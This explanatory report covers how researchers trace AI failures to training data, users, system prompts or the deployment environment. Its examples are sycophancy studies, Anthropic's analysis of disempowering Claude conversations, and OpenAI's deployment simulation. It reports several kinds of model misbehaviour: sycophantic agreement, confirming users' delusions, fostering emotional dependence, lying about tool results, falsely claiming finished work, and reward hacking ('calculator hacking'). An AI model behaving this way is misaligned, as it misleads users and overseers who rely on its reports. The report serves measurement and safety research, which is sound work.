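Swapping the labels slightly reduced the model's math score, while the other two changes did not. Ranking the whole dataset with the new method cost about $30, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients (the adjustments each example makes to the weights) and $500 for an AI judge. Both alternatives did better when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs, but the new method did best when they removed 30,000.

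Because the researchers changed only the training data, the drops in the failure rate measure its effect. OpenAI's investigation included no comparable experiment. Repeating one training stage on a 7-billion-parameter model takes far less compute than retraining GPT-5.5, but OpenAI could have run the experiment on a smaller model.

The method works less well when the cause is spread thinly across the training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines how often OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during the same kind of training stage, even though the data contained no explicit examples of the behaviour. Removing up to 60,000 pairs with Goodfire's method had little effect.

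The cause was the choice of models that wrote the replies. In one part of the data, a large and rather sycophantic model wrote every accepted reply, and a small model that rarely gave in wrote every rejected one. Training on that part produced a rate of 35%, and reversing the labels lowered it to 0.6%. An engineer reading the pairs one by one would have found nothing wrong.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds instead that, across several open models, most sycophancy is present before preference training, which often changes it little. The two studies used different tests, and the training recipe also matters. Blank and colleagues found that the original preference training of another model, Tülu 3, had slightly reduced sycophancy, but retraining the model on replies from the large and small models more than doubled the rate. A finding about which stage caused a behaviour may therefore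 hold only for one developer's recipe.

Tracing a behaviour to individual replies in reinforcement learning is harder still. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a habit into a small model by rewarding a nonsense word, then tested whether gradient-based methods could find the replies responsible. The methods scored more than four times better than chance, but so did ranking replies by gradient size alone, which used no information about the habit. Results for individual replies also changed from one training run to the next. Retraining without the rewarded replies gave a clearer answer. In a closely matched earlier experiment, it reduced the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random replies had no effect.

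OpenAI's filtering of creature words may also have achieved less than it seems. In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee tried to remove habits from a cut-down version of OLMo 3 by deleting the fine-tuning examples that seemed most responsible. Except for refusals, deleting the top 10% or 25% generally worked no better than deleting examples at random. When they removed all bold type from the data, the model still used bold in as many answers as before. They suspect that the model had already learned these habits as part of a general assistant character, which almost any fine-tuning brings out. If goblin metaphors had become part of GPT-5.5's character in the same way, a successor trained on its replies could pick up the habit even from examples that never mention goblins.

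## Why Claude's thumbs data could not separate users from models

Whether Claude leads people into false beliefs or decisions they would regret depends on what users ask for as well as what the model replies, so Anthropic could not rely on a word search to find such conversations. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues reported that these conversations had become more common among those that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They considered several causes and declined to choose between them.

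### What the researchers counted

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript rarely shows a person's values or what they did after the chat, so the researchers instead measured disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation is the kind that could lead to one of these outcomes.

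| Form | What happens in the conversation | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The model could give the user false beliefs | It confirms the user's delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments to the model | The user trusts only the model's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions that involve their values | The user delegates decisions in many areas of life |

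The study used a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe", so that no researcher had to read them.

Anthropic estimates that severe cases involving reality distortion occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, those involving value judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and those involving actions in about 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software development.

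The researchers checked the grader against human labels on 50 conversations. It matched the human label exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Fifty conversations are far too few to measure errors on events this rare. If the grader wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,600 as severe, about half of the severe reality distortion cases would be false alarms. A steady error would inflate the rates but could not by itself produce a rising trend.

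The grades also combine the user's behaviour with the model's. A user who objects to a doubtful claim lowers the severity, and the definitions of value judgment and action distortion refer mostly to what the user delegates. If more people began asking Claude what to do with their lives, and Claude answered as before, the measured potential would rise. Comparing models with this measure requires holding the users' requests fixed or grading the replies separately.

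### How users rated these conversations

Anthropic deletes ordinary chats after a limited time but keeps rated ones for longer, so the researchers used rated conversations to look at trends. They sampled about 43,000 a month from October 2024 to October 2025, and a smaller number from November 2025. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it is not merely a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than coding ones.

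The researchers also looked for "actualised" cases, conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted against their values. Some users had sent a message Claude drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". In the December sample, signs of actualised reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and of actualised action distortion in 0.018%.

Among rated conversations, those with actualised action or value judgment distortion received fewer thumbs-up than average, but those with actualised reality distortion still received more. Most users in the latter group still believed what Claude had confirmed, even after ending a relationship or confronting someone over it, so they had no reason to complain.

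Ratings for actualised action distortion are low partly because the researchers counted expressions of regret among the signs of it. The result for value judgments is even weaker, because they found no genuine example to check that classifier against. The ratings also cannot show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

If users approve of these conversations, training on their approval could make such conversations more common. To test one part of this possibility, the researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to invite a disempowering reply and drew 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a standard Anthropic preference model, a type of reward model, to pick the best reply to each conversation. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the replies overall.

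This experiment held the user's side fixed, so it tested only the scoring. The result is evidence against Anthropic's preference model strongly favouring such replies, but it does not rule out training as a cause. The experiment covered only one preference model, and the grader that sorted the replies was noisy.

### Five explanations for the rise

Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10% of rated conversations. Signs of vulnerability, such as bereavement or a mental health crisis, rose more than any other factor the researchers thought might make disempowerment more likely. By November 2025, about 4% of rated conversations involved moderate vulnerability.

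Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025, shortly before the sharp increase. But the rate climbed over several months, and the researchers argue that a release alone should have produced a sudden step. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, since users may take months to discover what a new model will do for them. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of Claude, which makes the models a less likely cause if its sycophancy tests resemble long personal conversations.

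A change in topics could explain part of the increase, because the six topics with the highest rates, which included mental health and personal relationships, all made up a larger share of rated conversations by the end of the period. The researchers found that the rate had also risen within those topics, so the change in topics cannot account for the whole increase.

People in distress may have made up a growing share of Claude's users. The researchers doubted that people's lives in general had become steadily harder over the year, but the kind of person using Claude could easily have changed.

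People may disclose more as they get used to a chatbot, and the researchers could not distinguish this from a change in who was using it. A transcript records only the troubles a user mentions, so someone who hid a divorce from Claude in January and described it in October would look like a newly vulnerable user.

Better models might also change which conversations people rate. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 300 complaints about broken code and 40 conversations with disempowerment potential. If a new model fixes most of the code problems and 200 of those complaints disappear, the same 40 conversations make up 5% of the rated total instead of 4%. Two trends in the data fit this explanation. Software development made up a shrinking share of rated conversations, and the share of ratings that were positive rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. But the researchers sampled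 almost the same number of ratings each month, so we can't tell from their figures whether the total number of complaints fell.

These causes can also trigger one another. A warmer model may attract people who want to talk about their problems, and those people may then rate it differently and confide in it more. The researchers concluded that several of the causes probably contributed and that their data did not support attributing the results to any particular model version.

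They also compared each topic's monthly popularity with its rate of disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. These correlations add little evidence, because any two quantities that rise or fall steadily over the same 14 months will correlate strongly, whether or not one affects the other.

### How much comes from a changed mix

Looking inside each topic showed that topic mix was not the whole cause, but not how much it contributed. Demographers have a formula for this, published by Evelyn Kitagawa in 1955 to compare death rates in populations of different ages. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out the version that splits a change in a rate into two parts:

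composition effect = sum over groups of (change in the group's share × its average rate)

within-group effect = sum over groups of (the group's average share × change in its rate)

Each average is the midpoint of the values before and after the change. Suppose that a chatbot's conversations are either personal or technical, with these invented figures:

| | Share before | Share after | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
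|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 10% | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Technical | 90% | 80% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.58% | 1.16% |

The overall failure rate doubles, rising by 0.58 percentage points. Personal chats gain 10 points of traffic at an average failure rate of 4.5%, and technical chats lose 10 points at 0.2%, so the composition effect is

0.10 × 4.5 − 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.43 points.

Only personal chats became more likely to fail. They rose by one point and averaged 15% of traffic, so the within-group effect is

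0.15 × 1 = 0.15 points.

About three quarters of the increase therefore comes from the changed mix. This share depends on using midpoints. The new mix would have added 0.38 points at the old failure rates, and the new failure rates would have added 0.10 with the old mix. The remaining 0.10 arises only because both changed. Kitagawa also published a version that reports this interaction separately. The midpoint version splits it equally between the mix and the failure rates, as the Shapley value does for two causes.

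The 0.15 points may have nothing to do with the model. Suppose some personal chats come from people in a crisis, for whom the failure rate is 12%, and the rest have a rate of 2%. If people in crisis go from 20% of personal chats to 30%, the failure rate for personal chats rises from 4% to 5% even though the model treats both groups as before. An analyst who split personal chats this way, using three groups instead of two, would find that the changed mix explains the whole increase. Sharma and colleagues had the same difficulty when they found rising rates within topics, because more vulnerable users or more disclosure could have produced them.

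A new model can also contribute to the composition effect. If its warmth drew more people into personal conversations, part of the 0.43 points is an effect of the model. The formula separates a change in the mix from changes within groups, but an analyst needs other evidence to find the cause of each.

Analysts who want to account for many characteristics at once can use the Oaxaca–Blinder method, which economists developed in 1973 to study wage gaps. They fit one regression for each period, estimating how strongly characteristics such as topic, conversation length and signs of distress predict failure. If *x* stands for the average characteristics and *b* for the regression coefficients, the change in the failure rate is

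(*x*₁ − *x*₀) · *b** + [*x*₁ · (*b*₁ − *b**) + *x*₀ · (*b** − *b*₀)]

where *b** is the average of *b*₀ and *b*₁. Economists call the first term "explained" and the bracket "unexplained". Oaxaca and Sierminska show that the method gives exactly Kitagawa's answer when the outcome is yes or no, the characteristics are exclusive categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one.

The "unexplained" part includes the effects of unobserved factors as well as real differences in how characteristics affect people, as *Decomposing mental health inequities* notes in its use of the method to study ethnic and gender gaps in the UK. For a chatbot, the unobserved factors include each user's reasons for opening the app and for pressing the thumbs button.

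Kitagawa's formula needs only the share and rate of each group. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that this makes it useful when individual records are confidential. Anthropic could publish such a breakdown without revealing any conversation. It would first have to assign each conversation to a single topic, because the topics in its December data overlap.

The formula can also show that a suspected cause is too small to matter. Disempowerment potential is more common in conversations that users liked, so a shift towards thumbs-up ratings would raise its overall rate. If it appeared in 5% of conversations with a thumbs-up and 3% of those with a thumbs-down, the actual rise in positive ratings, from 75.7% to 83.7%, would add only 0.16 percentage points to that rate.

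### Splitting the variation between users and models

The composition formula compares two periods. Variance decomposition instead estimates how much of the variation between conversations comes from users, from system prompts and from models.

Let *Y* be 1 if a conversation fails and 0 if it does not, and let *p* be the probability of failure for a particular combination of user, system prompt and model. The law of total variance splits the variance of *Y* into two parts:

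Var(*Y*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + Var(*p*)

The average of *p*(1 − *p*) is sampling noise, the variation that would remain if the same user repeatedly asked the same model the same question. Var(*p*) is the variation between combinations of user, question and model. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses the same law to split the variation in whether test answers are right or wrong into parts due to the question's difficulty, its wording and differences between runs.

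Var(*p*) splits further. With *U* for users, *P* for the system prompt and *T* for the model's training, it is

σ²(*U*) + σ²(*P*) + σ²(*T*) + σ²(*UP*) + σ²(*UT*) + σ²(*PT*) + σ²(*UPT*)

One-letter terms measure how much average failure rates differ between users, between system prompts or between models. Two- and three-letter terms are interaction effects. A large σ²(*UT*), for example, means that the worst model for one user is only slightly worse than the other models, or even better, for another user.

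Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, each use two models many times with the same system prompt, and their conversations fail at these invented rates:

| | Old model | New model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| Ben | 6% | 16% | 11% |
| Average | 4% | 10% | 7% |

The users' averages are each 4 points from the overall average of 7%, so the variance between users is 4², or 16. The models' averages are each 3 points away, so the variance between models is 9. Adding these effects gives a predicted rate of 14% for Ben with the new model, but the actual rate is 16%. Each of the four cells differs from its predicted rate by 2 points, so the interaction has a variance of 4. Users therefore account for 55% of the variation between the cells, models for 31% and the interaction for 14%.

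Sampling noise is much larger than all of these. With *Y* coded as 0 or 1, the variance between cells is 0.0029 and the noise variance is 0.0622, about 96% of the total. Yet Ben with the new model is eight times as likely to have a failure as Ana with the old one. When failures are rare, an analyst who knows the user and the model still cannot predict which conversation will fail. A company that reported "users explain 2% of the variance" would make an important difference look trivial.

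Analysts therefore usually fit yes-or-no outcomes with a mixed-effects logistic model, which works with the logarithm of the odds:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = average + user effect + system prompt effect + model effect + interactions

"Mixed" means that the equation includes both fixed and random effects. It estimates fixed effects, such as the difference between two named models, one by one. It treats random effects, such as those of thousands of users, as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. On this scale, sampling noise has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. If user effects have a standard deviation of 1 and model effects 0.5, with no other effects, users account for 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 3.29), or 22%, of the total variance, and models for 5.5%.

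The size of the interaction between users and models also depends on the scale used to measure failure. A model that doubles everyone's odds of failure raises a failure rate of 1% to about 2% and a rate of 10% to about 18%. The second increase is about eight times the first in percentage points, but the two are equal in log odds, so there is no interaction on that scale. An analyst who reports an interaction has to name the scale.

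### Why conversation logs cannot supply the answer

In the example, Ana and Ben each used both models. Suppose instead that Ana used only the old model and Ben only the new one. The logs would then contain two failure rates, 2% and 16%. Attributing the 14-point gap to Ben, to the new model, or to any mix of the two would fit the data perfectly, because adding a point to Ben's effect and subtracting one from the new model's leaves every prediction unchanged. Collecting a million more conversations would make the estimates of both rates more precise but would not help divide the gap.

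In statistical terms, the user and model effects are not identified. Identifying them requires data for the missing cells of the table, obtained either by crossing users with models (giving the same users several models) or by assigning models at random, as in an A/B test.

Claude's rated conversations had neither. Each conversation came from whichever model the user had at the time, and the models changed over the year, so their effects are mixed with those of everything else that changed. A new model can also come with new instructions, as Opus 4.7 did in Claude Code, which makes the effects of the model and the system prompt hard to separate too.

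The researchers also analysed each conversation in isolation and could not tell whether two came from the same person. With one conversation per user, a user who is prone to failures looks the same as one who was unlucky once. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI-graded benchmarks, where a single run cannot separate noise from the most complex interaction, so it runs everything three times. Anthropic has called for research that follows users over time, which would help with this part of the problem.

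Running the same request repeatedly measures only the random variation between runs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade language learners, explains that agreement between runs supports conclusions only about the prompt and model used.

The variances also add up only if the effects are independent, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains, and logs violate this assumption. If people with difficult problems tend to choose the strongest model, the user and model effects are correlated, and part of the variance can't be attributed to either alone. The same model label also may not always refer to the same system, since Kirgis and colleagues found the same API endpoint behaving quite differently two months later.

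The variance between Claude models would be hard to estimate even with a perfect experiment, because there are so few models. Three of them handled 96.5% of Claude's traffic in December 2025. If those three models' failure rates were known exactly, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between models would still run from about half the estimate to more than six times it. It makes more sense to treat the models as fixed effects and report the difference between each pair.

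### What crossed and randomised studies have found

Researchers who can choose which model answers which prompt have estimated some of these components. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for creative uses of a plastic bottle. They worded the request in 10 ways and ran every combination of model and wording 100 times. They measured how original the ideas were and how many each reply contained.

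In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used about 115,000 votes from Arena, where users compare replies from two randomly chosen models, to estimate how much people value accuracy, length, formatting and other features. They then collected replies from 10 models to 4,916 prompts and calculated how much an average user would value each reply.

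| Outcome | Model | Prompt | Model × prompt | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality (Haase and colleagues) | 40.9% | 36.4% | 12.1% | 10.6% |
| Number of ideas (Haase and colleagues) | 51.3% | 4.2% | 10.8% | 33.7% |
| Value to the average user (Fradkin and colleagues) | 7.4% | 44% | 24% | 25% |

The model's share ranges from 7% to 51%, and can be higher. In *DEPART* (2026), a study of tests in many languages, the model accounted for 66.7% of the variance on language-understanding tasks, and the interaction between model and language for about 7%. These figures depend on the models and prompts each study chose. Haase and colleagues included models ranging from the small Mistral Nemo to Gemini 3 Pro, which increases the model's share, and used ten wordings of one question, which limits the prompt's share. Fradkin and colleagues compared ten fairly capable models on thousands of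 different questions. Neither result can be used to predict how much of Claude's disempowerment potential comes from the model.

Haase and colleagues used each provider's default settings, so the "model" component in their study combines the effects of training with those of the defaults, which are part of the product layer. A company that wanted to separate the two would also have to vary the settings.

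None of the figures in the table includes a component for users. Fradkin and colleagues estimated how much tastes differ by simulating users whose preferences matched the spread in the votes. If each simulated user had to use one model for everything, 53% would be best served by a model other than the one that is best for the average user. Choosing the best of ten replies to each prompt beat always using the best single model 54% of the time, and also accounting for the user's tastes raised this to 65%. The interaction between user and model is therefore considerable for preferences. The same could be true of failures, but a user may dislike a reply with no faults or like a faulty one.

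Arena assigned models at random, so the models in each comparison did not depend on the users' tastes. Claude's data lacked this safeguard. But Arena users still choose whether to vote, as Claude's users choose whether to press a thumb, and they may be more likely to vote when a reply suits them. The votes were also not linked to individuals, so if one person wanted a long answer on Monday and a short one on Tuesday, that change would be counted as a difference between users.

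Anthropic could avoid both problems in a live test. After its next release, it could keep a random 5% of users on the old model for three months, grade a random sample of conversations from both groups, and link each user's conversations under a code. The difference between the groups would be the effect of the new model, and the spread between users within each group would give the user component. The drawback is that some customers would have to wait for a better model, or the company would have to keep running an old one. Counterfactual replay with several models also crosses users with models, but without giving any customer the worse reply.

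## Replaying old conversations with a new model at OpenAI

Before customers use a new model, OpenAI forecasts how often it will misbehave through large-scale counterfactual replay, which the company calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of failure in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or encouraging unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The other nine include inventing facts, lying about what a tool returned and falsely claiming to have finished work.

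The researchers credit the idea to Bottou and colleagues, whose 2013 paper on computational advertising treated changes to a deployed learning system as counterfactual interventions. Three members of the OpenAI team also wrote about "production evaluations" in December 2025, and the 2026 study slightly refines the categories of misaligned behaviour from that work.

### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

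1. Engineers take a random sample of user messages from the old model's recent conversations. For each one they keep the prefix, which is the conversation up to and including that message, and discard everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, running in software that resembles the live product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of failure that nobody has seen before.
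4. An AI grader with fixed instructions checks each reply for every known kind of failure. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies, and engineers compare the results with the forecast.

If the sample included the conversation with the man who wanted to resign before midnight, the prefix would end with his request for the chatbot's opinion, and the new model would answer in place of the old one.

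When both models answer the same prefixes, a change in the mix of users or topics cannot explain a difference between their answers, as it could in Anthropic's rated conversations. The sample still isn't representative of all ChatGPT use, because OpenAI included only users who let it use their data to improve its models, and left out Enterprise accounts, Temporary Chats and conversations with file attachments. The test could therefore miss failures that involve attachments, such as frequently misreading uploaded contracts.

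The replay covers only one reply, so it leaves out how the user would have responded. The researchers simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found that this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The other uses the previous model's failure rate as the forecast for the new model.

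The simulation was better than Challenging Prompts at predicting the direction of large changes. Among types of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. The simulation's one error concerned sexual content. It predicted a fall for GPT-5.2, but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies.

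The gap is less impressive than it first appears. Three of the six errors for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test, and the researchers counted these ties as wrong. The simulation predicted all three changes in extremism correctly, but on little evidence. Its estimate for GPT-5.1 rose from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000, or about one extra case in 200,000 replies. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9, so neither did much better than chance.

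The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, but made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in retrospect. Only four of the 13 large changes involved GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, and Challenging Prompts got two right.

The forecast rates were often fairly close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, equivalent to forecasting either 15 or about 7 cases per 100,000 when the real figure is 10. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. But even a poor forecasting method can achieve a high correlation, because some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming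 that nothing had changed.

### The failed test and the amended forecasts

The researchers had registered a prediction that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change for GPT-5.4, and the results did not support it. They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real outcome. If a forecast gives a failure rate of *p*, and *K* of *N* real replies fail, the penalty is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

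The simulation had the lower (better) penalty in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. To test whether chance could explain the average difference, the researchers reversed the signs of the category differences in every possible combination. The simulation did at least as well as its actual result in 66% of these combinations, so the test gave no evidence of an advantage.

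With only 20 categories, a few common failures had a large influence on this result. The simulation forecast 127 cases of invented facts per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 322, much closer to the previous model's rate of 268. Without that category, the average would have favoured the simulation. The simulation did far better on lying about tools, where it forecast 198 cases and the real figure was 207, while the previous model's rate was 65.

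Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation predicted the new rate more accurately than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 others. This comparison favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories chosen because they changed. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

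The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. After seeing the results, they found and corrected two errors in the comparison figures.

| Forecasts | Better than previous rate | Better than Challenging Prompts |
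|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 categories (*p* = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (*p* = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing results | 12 of 20 (*p* = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006) |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (*p* = 0.047) |

Both corrections made the simulation look worse. One fixed a typing error that had given the previous model's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. Williams and colleagues disclose all three versions and advise against treating the final result for Challenging Prompts as confirmed, although its p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The forecasts that existed before the release did not significantly beat either alternative.

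### Dividing a change into three parts

Write *r*(*X*→*Y*) for the failure rate when model *X* answers prefixes from model *Y*'s deployment, and *r*(*X*) for the real failure rate when *X* is in use. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is then *r*(5.4→5.2), because the prefixes came from GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues use one more rate, *r*(5.4→5.4), to find out where a forecast went wrong:

- The environment error is the ratio between *r*(5.4→5.4) and *r*(5.4). The model and the kind of conversation are the same on both sides, so a difference beyond chance comes from the replay itself, for example from unrealistic tools or different sampling settings.
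- The prefix error is the ratio between *r*(5.4→5.2) and *r*(5.4→5.4). The model and the replay software are the same, and only the source of the conversations differs.

The two errors can partly cancel. Most of the largest errors came from the environment, and with a perfect replay the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. This surprised the researchers and was good news for OpenAI, because engineers can improve the replay more easily than they can predict how people will use a new model.

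The same rates can also help explain why failures became more or less common after a release. The formula below is this report's own rearrangement of them and does not appear in the paper:

*r*(*X*) − *r*(*Y*) = [*r*(*X*→*Y*) − *r*(*Y*→*Y*)] + [*r*(*X*→*X*) − *r*(*X*→*Y*)] + [(*r*(*X*) − *r*(*X*→*X*)) − (*r*(*Y*) − *r*(*Y*→*Y*))]

The three brackets are the model effect, the prefix shift and the environment gap. Everything except *r*(*X*) and *r*(*Y*) cancels, so the parts always add up to the full change. Suppose a company measures these rates, which are invented:

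| Model | Prefixes from | Setting | Rate | Failures per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old model's deployment | Live product | *r*(*Y*) | 20 |
| Old | Old model's deployment | Replay | *r*(*Y*→*Y*) | 16 |
| New | Old model's deployment | Replay | *r*(*X*→*Y*) | 28 |
| New | New model's deployment | Replay | *r*(*X*→*X*) | 34 |
| New | New model's deployment | Live product | *r*(*X*) | 41 |

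Failures rise by 21 per 100,000. The new model fails more often than the old one on the same messages, and this model effect accounts for 28 − 16 = 12 of the increase. The prefix shift accounts for another 34 − 28 = 6. The remaining 3 is the environment gap, because the replay misses 7 of the new model's failures and 4 of the old one's.

Before the release, the company can estimate only the model effect, because it has no prefixes from the new model's deployment until people have used it. Subtracting the old model's live rate from the forecast would give 28 − 20 = 8, which underestimates the model effect because the replay misses some failures that the live product would have produced.

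OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) avoids this mistake by comparing one simulation with another. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It forecast that the new model would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content, roughly 40% fewer unacceptable replies about mental health, and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. The company used a lenient 10% significance threshold and did not correct for testing many categories. With about 20 categories, chance alone could produce up to two significant findings, and OpenAI reported four.

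Comparing relative changes in failure rates can remove an error that remains when analysts subtract the rates. If a replay reproduces only half of each model's failures, a real rise from 20 to 40 appears as a rise from 10 to 20. Subtraction then gives a model effect of 10 and an environment gap of another 10, although failures doubled in both deployment and the replay. Neither comparison works if the replay misses a larger share of one model's failures than of the other's.

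### What the model effect and the prefix shift contain

As in an A/B test, the comparison isolates the effect of training only if both models run with the same system prompt and settings. If these differ, engineers have to replay the prefixes again with the new model and the old prompt and settings to isolate it.

The prefix shift is even harder to interpret. It includes changes in who uses the product and what they ask, but it may not come only from users, because a prefix also contains the model's earlier replies. Suppose the new model flatters people early in a conversation, and they respond by describing riskier plans. The prefixes from its deployment will contain both the flattery and the plans, and the model may fail more often when it continues them. Part of the prefix shift is then the new model's own effect. The forecast leaves this effect out because it has the new model continue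 conversations in which the old model wrote the earlier replies.

One way to reduce this problem is to compare only the opening messages from the two deployments, since no earlier reply in the same chat could have influenced them. People may still have learned from previous chats what to ask, and the comparison would miss failures that only develop late in a conversation.

As with Grok's instructions and provocative users, the size of each part depends on which change is made first. The formula changes the model first, which gives a model effect of 12 and a prefix shift of 6. Suppose the old model fails 18 times per 100,000 replies on the new prefixes. Changing the prefixes first would then give a prefix shift of 18 − 16 = 2 and a model effect of 34 − 18 = 16. Each part differs by 4 between the two orders, and this difference is the interaction effect.

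### Two increases that the simulation missed

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, down from 11.0 for the previous model. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

When GPT-5.4 was replayed on prefixes from its own deployment, the rate was at most about 4 per 100,000, since the prefix error was never more than a factor of about 2.5. Nearly all of the missing cases therefore disappeared in the replay, even when the conversations came from GPT-5.4's own deployment. This is evidence against what an analyst might conclude from these three figures alone, which is that the new model was better and that a change in what people asked had caused the rise.

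The researchers suspect that most of the environment error arose because the replay used different sampling software from the live product, a difference they have since corrected. The environment gap measures what the replay failed to reproduce, which can include effects of training, so a large gap does not mean that the product layer caused the failure. For example, OpenAI describes calculator hacking as reward hacking, a habit of earning a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. Training may well have produced the habit, which then appeared only when the model had the live product's tools and settings.

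This also makes it less reassuring that OpenAI later found no calculator hacking when it simulated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had changed its simulation considerably by then, but the earlier version had also forecast very little calculator hacking.

The simulation made a more worrying error on emotional reliance, meaning replies that encourage harmful dependence on the chatbot. It forecast that the rate would fall slightly, from 12.6 per 100,000 with the previous model to 10.6, but the rate rose to 32.1. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because that rate means more than 200 flagged replies in a sample of about 700,000 conversations.

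A change in the conversations could explain part of this miss. A prefix error of 2.5 would have raised the forecast from 10.6 to 26.5, still below the real rate, so the replay must also have missed some failures. The paper does not discuss the cause of this error. OpenAI's tests with simulated users in long conversations also failed to predict the rise. In results published in July 2026, 98.5% of GPT-5.4's replies in the emotional reliance test followed the rules, compared with 95.3% for GPT-5.2, so staff who relied on both tests would have expected an improvement.

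### Changes within a single deployment

Failure rates also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median variation between one model and the next. Above the 75th percentile, the variation between models was larger, so the largest changes tended to coincide with a new model.

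So for a typical kind of failure, a company that compares the week before a release with the week after may mostly be measuring ordinary variation. Some of that variation may come from users, who ask about different things in exam season and over the holidays. But OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each deployment, and these figures cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effects of users' habits.

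Some of the variation is probably chance. The sample for GPT-5.2 contains about 200,000 conversations over seven weeks, or fewer than 30,000 a week. A failure that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies would appear about three times in a typical week, but could easily appear twice one week and five times the next.

Engineers could separate the causes by replaying the same prefixes with each week's system prompt, then replaying each week's prefixes with the same system prompt. The researchers report neither test. They suggest taking prefixes from the most recent weeks, which should resemble the coming deployment more closely than prefixes from the longer periods they used.

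### Replaying agents

Replay is much harder when the model works as an agent. Suppose a programmer asks Codex to fix a failing test, and the old model reads three files before making a change. If the new model opens a fourth file, the log has no record of that file's contents. One task can involve hundreds of steps, each depending on earlier results.

Engineers can't simply let the new model use the real tools. The files and online services may have changed since the original task, and an untested model might delete data or leak a password, which are among the harms the simulation is meant to predict.

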